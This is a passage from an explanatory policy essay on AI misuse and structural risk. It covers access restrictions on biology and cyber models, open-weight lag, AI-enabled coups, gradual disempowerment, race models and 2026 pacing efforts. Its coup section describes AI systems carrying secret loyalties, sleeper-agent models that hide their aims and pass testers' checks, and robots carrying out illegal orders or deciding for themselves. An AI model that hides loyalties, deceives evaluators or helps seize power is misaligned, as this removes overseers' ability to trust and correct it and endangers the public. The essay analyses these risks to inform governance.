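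The virologist model falls on the last branch of the tree. Someone who used it to make a contagious pathogen would need to succeed only once, and the pathogen would then spread on its own. Defenders could use the same model to design a vaccine, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. That branch leads to limiting access, provided the model really can help someone make a pathogen.

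### The biology trial

Written tests suggest that AI could help, although answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. Models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at solving laboratory problems, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the practical work. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of such work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory, in four-hour sessions five days a week, and attempted five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was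 harmless and carried a gene for a glowing protein.

Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group received protocols or guidance on which materials to use.

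The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance easily explains. AI may have helped more with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of its users succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others. AI users also tended to get further through each procedure. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

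The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without it. They calculate that, with so few successes, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore modestly reduce the success rate or more than double it.

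Unlike these novices, who were given materials and a laboratory, a terrorist group would have to buy the materials, equip a laboratory and join the separate steps into one project. But it might include a trained biologist or someone better at getting useful answers from a model, and it would not have to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and their users keep improving.

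The result weakens the second premise for the average novice using the AI of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about a skilled group using the AI of late 2026. In biology, supporters of an access ban therefore have to rely on precaution, because they would be acting before anyone had shown that AI helps substantially.

### Restricted releases

The evidence is stronger in cybersecurity, where AI companies have begun to restrict access though no law requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public. Zvi's blog post *Claude Mythos #2* quotes Anthropic's description of the model as a "step-change". The model finds software flaws that the developers don't know about, with little human guidance, and can often turn them into working attacks. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 21* reported that, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic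 gave key companies a head start in repairing their software. The newsletter also includes a necessarily speculative estimate that publishing the model's weights would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI has tried to restrict access by user rather than withhold a whole model. According to the software developer Simon Willison, it trained a variant called GPT-5.4-Cyber to answer more security questions and offered it to defenders under the name "trusted access". OpenAI presented the variant as preparation for the more capable models it expected over the next few months. Trusted access puts the third of Hendrycks and colleagues' controls into practice, although OpenAI itself decides whom to trust.

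Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, doubts that Anthropic acted only out of caution. He points out that Mythos is very expensive to run and that hinting at abilities outsiders can't check may raise the company's valuation. He adds that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable to Mythos, and that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

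Withholding one model does little if a rival sells another that is just as good. But OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-5.5 and ban those who abuse it. Once the weights of an equally capable model are public, nobody can monitor or ban its users, so how long this protection lasts depends mainly on how soon such weights become public.

### How long a restriction protects

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated the delay by comparing two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. In the first test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for people with some technical background to ones that normally require an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one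 released five months earlier.

The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. Overall, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

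If one company withholds a model while every other developer carries on, the restriction protects people only until somebody publishes an equivalent. If open models lag by four to seven months, counting from April 2026, one as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. With the longer lag of 2025, it would appear between October 2026 and February 2027.

These dates are only a projection, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The lag may therefore be longer for the hardest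 attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks it was capable of.

Whether a few months are enough depends on how long the defence takes:

**months of exposure = months the defence takes − months of lag**

A lag of four to seven months is long enough for a software company that can repair its product in three. A water company that needs two years would still be vulnerable for 17 to 20 months after attackers get the tool. To close that gap by restriction alone, a government would have to stop every developer in the world from publishing an equivalent during those months. An American law could not do this, since the leading open-weight models in these tests are Chinese. US and Chinese experts discuss whether their governments could cooperate against misuse by non-state groups in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays published by Brookings.

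Once a capability is public, it is cheap to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a forty-fifth as much. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for urgent action on AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes their call to mean that they no longer think anyone can restrict such tools to benign users.

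### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool under human control. They argue that nonproliferation, or limiting who can build and obtain capable models, is both unenforceable and harmful. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, training gets cheaper every year, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. To keep enforcing the restriction, a government would have to watch more and more people. The restriction would also leave society dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect every product built on them.

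They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much, because the model often can't tell what a request is for. A criminal who wants to trick an employee might ask it to summarise her public profile and then to write a persuasive email, both of which are ordinary requests. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training are better defences because they guard against later steps of an attack. For biological weapons, they would screen orders of synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

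The argument about safeguards also supports the case for restricting access. If a company can't reliably make its model refuse harmful requests, someone who expects attackers to win will want the ban to apply at an earlier stage and keep the model from the public altogether.

In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons and encryption. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and at times military force, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and AI has no equivalent. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan accept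 that limiting access to advanced AI may help in the short run, but if it gains only a few months, they want governments to use those months to strengthen defences.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, replies to Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees that terrorists will try to use AI and that a single attack could kill millions. But she objects that a ban meant to prevent misuse has to stop a fixed level of capability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. The falling costs that weaken MIRI's training cap could make that level achievable on a good gaming chip in a couple of years. She would therefore use the lag before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, but opposes trying to make them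 permanent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already recommended preparing society for AI's spread, because controlling it gets harder as the number of developers grows.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they destroy, without giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this programme decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. Pocket testers detect the new virus in the air, filters remove much of it from buildings, and enough people follow the testers' instructions to wear masks or stay at home. In this scenario, nobody had to decide in advance who could be trusted with biotechnology. Buterin doubts anyone could decide this well, since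 the trusted authority may itself be the source of the danger. He notes that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic.

### When defences arrive late

These defences take time to build, and supporters of restriction can ask what happens in the meantime. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent catastrophic attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that governments have invested little in resilience so far.

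Their broader theory makes this problem worse. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, though they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for this process. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that adoption will be slow. But if it is, it would delay the defence more than the attack, because defenders such as hospitals are among the organisations that adopt new tools slowly.

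Buterin thinks the strongest criticism of his programme is that it needs decades, while AGI may be only a few years away. If liability rules proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. To make this possible, large AI chips might need fresh signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all such chips or none, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. Even when defences are late, he prefers a pause for everyone to a list of approved users.

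### The offence–defence balance as the crux

The offence–defence balance is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor think it favours defenders when AI tools are used to find software flaws, and say that restricting those tools would be counterproductive unless the balance changed. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a hands-off policy because they think attackers have the advantage in the most dangerous fields. The balance is a crux in the strict sense, because the same evidence could change either side's mind.

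For software, the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that automated tools that find flaws faster than any human could became a standard part of defence, even though anyone could download them. But Mythos is more useful to an attacker than a tool that only finds flaws, because it can often turn them into working attacks as well. Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must now spend more than attackers on looking for flaws, because models find more of them the more computing they use. That favours a large company over a small hospital. It may also favour widely used open-source software, because its users can share the cost of checking it. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* also argues that open tools help defenders, though the company has an interest in openness.

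A technical advance could shift the balance toward defenders. According to Bankless, Buterin has argued that AI could make it practical to prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. Attackers would then be unable to find the flaws that the proof rules out, however long they searched. But the proof would cover only the properties that somebody had thought to specify, and old systems would remain vulnerable until their owners replaced them.

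Nothing comparable protects a human body from a new virus. Someone could therefore reasonably conclude that AI favours defence in software and attack in biology, and want only the biological capabilities restricted. A company that runs its own model can do this by answering questions about code and refusing those about viruses, but publishing the weights releases everything the model can do. Training a model without the dangerous knowledge might work for virology. It would be much harder for hacking if Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* is right that most of the skill comes from being very good at coding, because removing the hacking skill would then make the model a worse programmer.

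## Why structural risk leads to bans on concentrated power and on races

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, approved companies and governments would hold dangerous models. They might use these models to take power at home, or compete with one another so hard that they neglect safety. Both dangers are structural because they come from how power is distributed and the incentives this creates.

Plans to prevent a takeover forbid any person or small group from having sole control of advanced AI, while plans to prevent a race forbid developers from competing on speed or slow them all down together. These remedies can conflict, because having more developers spreads power but intensifies competition, while merging them ends the competition but concentrates power.

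### Three routes to a coup

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers to carry out orders, and can't govern if they all refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. The systems they describe would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers. A plotter wouldn't need a whole army of robots, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

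One route to concentrated power is to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader. Forethought imagines military officials hurrying to buy robot soldiers as tensions rise with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, since he is formally their commander. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority. If he later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out, even though none of their designers was planning a coup.

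The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose AI systems do most of the research at an AI company. The chief executive could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him while it appears to serve its customers. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, including a system later sold to an army. The army's testers might miss it, because the tampering happened long before the sale and the system would be trying to pass their tests. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aim until they can act on it. But Davidson and his co-authors concede that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model today would be very difficult.

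The third route is exclusive access, which can work even if the government and the army have not adopted AI. Someone with sole use of a superhuman system could have it develop weapons in secret, or plan a takeover through propaganda, elections and legal loopholes. Forethought expects access to narrow because fewer companies will be able to afford the largest training runs, and because each company will let fewer people use the most dangerous abilities and will need fewer people once AI can do the research. Restrictions meant to stop terrorists add to this danger if chief executives and heads of state can exempt themselves.

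A coup is also misuse, since somebody intends it. But punishment is a poor remedy when the people best placed to seize power are the ones who would enforce the law. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want rules against the arrangements that make a coup easy, no matter who would benefit.

### Rules against coups

They propose eight rules, which they present as preliminary.

| Subject of the rule | What it forbids | What it should prevent |
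|---|---|---|
| Obedience to law | AI systems helping anyone break the law, for instance by joining a coup | Every route |
| Military command | One person controlling enough military AI to stage a coup | Robots that obey a single leader |
| AI research | AI systems helping anyone get round a project's security or insert a secret loyalty | Secret loyalties |
| Military suppliers | Relying on a single AI project to develop military systems | Secret loyalties |
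| Hacking ability | Deploying it widely before defenders have used it to secure critical systems | Hacked military robots |
| Weapons research | Companies or small groups of officials using powerful AI for it without oversight | A secret private army |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | Keeping these abilities within a small group | Exclusive access |
| Government AI | Using it to serve a party or entrench the officials in power | The gradual removal of checks on a leader |

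None of these rules limits how capable AI may become. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Forethought would keep some military abilities away from the public. But several bodies that can check one another, including legislative committees, would oversee those abilities. Auditors, company staff and representatives of every major party would share access to less dangerous abilities, such as strategic planning.

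A dangerous ability is most dangerous when only one party has it. A ban on using such an ability is therefore safe only if nobody can evade it, because anyone who did would become the sole holder. MIRI's proposed halt on training has the same problem, since a developer who broke it without being caught might have no rival of equal power.

A leader determined to seize power could try to abolish the rules first. *AI-Enabled Coups* replies that some rules would be hard for a leader to abolish alone. For example, a government can't rewrite the terms of service in its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't dismantle a series of safeguards to get it. This is a reason to adopt the rules early, before anyone knows who will be in a position to abuse the technology. These replies are much less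 reassuring about a leader who already controls the legislature and the courts.

The rule about obeying the law is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts may disagree about which orders are legal. Robots that refuse illegal orders would have to decide for themselves, and their decision could determine who governs. Someone who fears misaligned AI would not want AI to have that role. The rule works only if developers can reliably train an AI to respect the law, which is close to what MIRI doubts they can do.

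### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Krueger and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. As AI replaces human work and thought, companies and governments have less reason to consider people's wishes. The effects reinforce one another, since those who gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process, even if nobody has broken a law and no AI has rebelled.

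Forethought points to a similar mechanism in countries rich in oil and other natural resources. Governments funded by these resources rather than by taxes on their citizens often become less accountable to those citizens. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect, because a government could lose workers' support without losing its income.

It is hard to decide what to prohibit in this case. A firm that replaces a clerk with software does nothing terrible. The harm comes from the combined effect of many such replacements, as in Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario. Banning each replacement would be absurd. A limit on the total, such as a cap on the share of a country's income that may come from AI, would at least target the damage, but no single firm would be responsible for exceeding it.

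Another possibility is to reserve certain decisions for people. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Somebody can break this rule, but a commander can also comply with it while approving whatever the machine recommends. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits are clear. In other fields, such a rule could keep people in office long after they had stopped influencing the outcome.

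If no one commits an offense at any later step, the remaining step that a ban could target is building the AI. Alexandr Wang, one of Hendrycks's co-authors and now Meta's chief AI officer, argued in a November 2026 essay against a "handover" of society to AI. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA reported that he asked AI researchers to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on ASI. Her demand is easier to write into law than Wang's because a training run is easier to define than a handover.

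### Why competitors cut corners

Fear of concentrated power is a reason to want several developers, but having several can also be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why.

In the model, a number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

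**score = capability − safety**

and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

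Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, neither knows its own capability or its rival's, and both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety level, and so does its rival. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further 0.01 cut are both 0.005.

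The chance of a disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team has a 25 per cent chance of success. If both had chosen complete safety, there would have been no risk of disaster and each would have had a 50 per cent chance of success. But a promise to do so would not hold by itself, because if one team kept it, the other would do best by secretly cutting its safety to about 0.82. This would raise the cheat's chance of success from 50 to 54 per cent and reduce the honest team's to 33 per cent. An agreement therefore needs a way to check what the teams are doing.

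With any number of teams that know nothing about capability, the safety level at which they stop is

**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability chooses *c* ÷ (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1). With two fully hostile teams, that is half its capability, so weak teams take the largest risks. If everyone knows everything, the leader can afford precautions only in proportion to its lead, and its safety level is the lead divided by *e*, up to 1.

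The table gives the chance of a disaster from these formulas when the maximum capability is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every version of the model, less enmity between rivals means less risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk is also always lowest when the rivals know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. This finding is a problem for anti-coup rules, because Forethought wants companies to tell outsiders how capable their systems are. Rivals who were still racing could take more risks if they got that information.

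Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then likely to be a skilled team with no need to take risks. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

The model shows that teams can produce a high risk even when each acts sensibly and wants its own AI to work, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes a single prize and that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, whereas real developers disagree about what is safe. A developer who thinks a dangerous system is harmless will launch it even without competitive pressure. The model also leaves out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

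A ban on racing must therefore apply to everyone at once, and it must limit something inspectors can check. Inspectors can't measure a company's safety level directly, so anti-race plans limit substitutes, such as the computing power used in training or the rate at which developers may move to more capable systems.

### A race between the United States and China

Countries could race as companies do, but countries also have armies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that if the United States raced China to superintelligence, it could lose the race, provoke a war, or, along with everyone else, lose control of the AI.

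Each side risks losing the race because at most one can win. The race could also lead to war. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and go to war. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for such a conflict. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would attack just to stop its rival's AI programme.

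The third danger, which is new, is that a race encourages countries to neglect safety, because building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race would also make the two countries more secretive and less willing to work together on safety research. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think like that might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

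Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want the United States to race. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on alignment. In Armstrong's model, too, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes both that China would not start a war before the United States won the race and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside America.

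They also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour don't suggest that it is rushing to build superintelligence. Much of the talk of a race comes from the American technology industry, which has an interest in avoiding regulation. This evidence covers only what China does openly. Even a false belief in a race can do damage, though. In the model, a team that wrongly thinks it has a rival cuts safety as much as a team that does have one, and China may feel it has to start racing if the United States insists that it already is.

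Despite these fears, Rendall and colleagues doubt that a general ban would work. They question whether states would accept the monitoring, and expect better algorithms to eventually make ASI possible on ordinary hardware. They would rather have each country research safety and share what it finds. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. The same applies to AI, since no country gains if its rival loses control of its AI.

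Sharing safety research could work without an agreement or inspectors. If researchers found an alignment method that barely slowed development, a developer would gain little by leaving it out, and in Armstrong's model the risk falls when skipping precautions gives less of an advantage. But if safety remains slow and expensive, a racing country could read its rival's safety research and still not apply it. The disagreement between those who want to ban races and those who think shared research would be enough therefore depends partly on whether safety can become fast and inexpensive.

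### Attempts to slow down in 2026

By July 2026, leading AI developers were saying that they might soon need to slow down but that none could risk doing so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two people both do worse because each pursues his own advantage. The two teams in the model do worse for the same reason.

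On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a non-binding open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories worried about AI that automates AI research. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

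In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all the leading laboratories to go further and immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing arrangement (New York State Assembly, 2026). This non-binding request was for the companies to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capability.

Amodei made his own proposal that month in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company could help catch the kind of cheating that benefits a team in the two-team example. But evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, and the other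 two steps, which would, depend on other companies and governments.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, not only for ASI.) The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could follow it and still race.

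The US and Chinese governments started talking at about the same time. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that a new dialogue would meet by November. Both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not prevent the accident itself.

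The agreement on military decisions followed when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. It would limit how the two countries use AI, but not how fast they develop it. VOA reported that it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, in which the United States "must stay ahead". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump announcing "joint guardrails" and also saying that "whoever wins SI wins". Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

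None of these documents forbids a race. Binding law has had more effect on individual companies. Fortune reported that export controls took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service for several weeks. But those controls restrict who may use a model, so a company can keep training its successor while they are in force.

The weak commitments may still be useful as preparation. In the model, a promise of complete safety fails because each team can gain by secretly breaking it, so tools for checking compliance must exist before any agreement that relies on them. The employees asked for those tools. The dialogue might also reduce enmity a little, though it seems unlikely to do much while each government treats the other's success as a defeat.

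### Merging the competitors

The most direct way to end a race is to leave only one team in it. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. When teams are fully hostile to each other and know nothing about capability, going from five teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent.

People who fear a coup see the merged project itself as the danger. Forethought illustrates this with a story set in 2030, in which the US government combines all frontier AI development under one director. He replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them plant secret loyalties in everything they build. No outside body can detect the loyalties, because the project is far ahead of everyone who might inspect it. The army buys the systems, and when the director disagrees with the president, he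 has the army's robots surround the White House.

Several developers of similar ability could have prevented this. They could have audited one another's systems, and an army that bought from more than one would not have depended on a single supplier's honesty. Competition for customers also gives each developer a reason, which a monopoly doesn't have, to sell its best systems widely.

Forethought admits that merging has advantages. Besides ending the race, it would leave more money for safety and make it easier to protect the weights from thieves. Forethought therefore doesn't want an absolute ban on a single project. It would avoid one unless it was necessary to reduce other risks, and then attach conditions. The courts, the legislature and ideally allied countries would oversee the project, no official could decide too much alone, and several companies could sell access to what it built.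 This is a reasonable answer if the overseers can understand what they are looking at, but in the story they can't.

Another way to make the race safer is to reduce the enmity between teams and leave them separate. When teams know nothing about capability, enmity and the number of teams affect safety only through their product, *e* × *n*, so halving the enmity improves safety as much as halving the number of teams. Developers who agreed to share the benefits of whichever AI came first would have less to lose from a rival's success, and no one would have to hand over control to a central project. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and sharing technology for this reason, as well as merging teams. Such agreements may be harder to reach between countries than between companies, but merging American companies wouldn't end the race with China either.

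The conflict is sharpest over the size of the leader's lead. When all teams in the model know how far along the others are, the leading team is safer the further ahead it is, because it can use its lead to take precautions instead of rushing. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2. But a large lead also leaves nobody able to check the leader, and Forethought considers such a lead one of the main conditions for a coup.

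An enforced limit on pace could avoid that choice, because precautions would depend on the limit rather than on one developer having a lead. Several developers could then stay close enough to check one another without skipping precautions to keep up. A limit that froze every developer in place would preserve the leader's advantage, while one that held back only the most advanced systems would let the others catch up. Either limit would also need an authority that could order all developers to slow down, and Forethought's objection to sole control would apply to that authority as much as to any company.

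## Whether rival projects or first strikes are the offence

A state that trusts no common authority to slow its rivals' AI projects can try to stop them itself by hacking or bombing the rivals' data centres. Some authors would allow such a first strike because they regard the rival's project as the offence. Others want to prevent the strike because it could start a war between nuclear powers. An author's position depends largely on how much power they expect the leading project to gain.

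### What a decisive advantage would take

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets its holder impose its will on all rivals, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let the holder do this while suffering almost no harm. A country with only a decisive advantage might be certain to win a war and still not attack, because a few of the rival's surviving warheads could destroy some of the attacker's cities.

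The usual account of how a country could get so far ahead begins with a small lead. The country automates AI research, and its systems design better successors faster than researchers elsewhere can. Once the lead is large, the country uses its AI to invent weapons that nobody else can counter. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention missile defences, new kinds of drones and highly destructive cyberweapons. They think the ability to keep making breakthroughs would matter more than any single weapon.

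The last step is the most doubtful if the rival has nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a country would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear forces at once or stop practically every weapon they launched. Destroying them would mean finding all the submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at the same time, and the rival could add decoys. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the operation's chance of success. Even perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a country that feared it could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory in advance.

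Fearon cites North Korea as an example of how little wealth counts against nuclear weapons. It has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He therefore expects that a country made enormously rich by AGI still could not conquer China or the United States.

This argument is strong but applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, so a decisive advantage over everyone else remains possible. Fearon accepts that the argument would fail if AGI gave one side highly effective mind control, which he does not expect. He takes no position on AI that pursues its own goals.

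He also considers what would follow if AGI could do anything that physics allows. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. The only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI work everywhere, by force if necessary. On this reasoning, belief in an almost unlimited advantage is a better argument for a universal ban than for a national race.

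### Expecting one dominant power and wanting one

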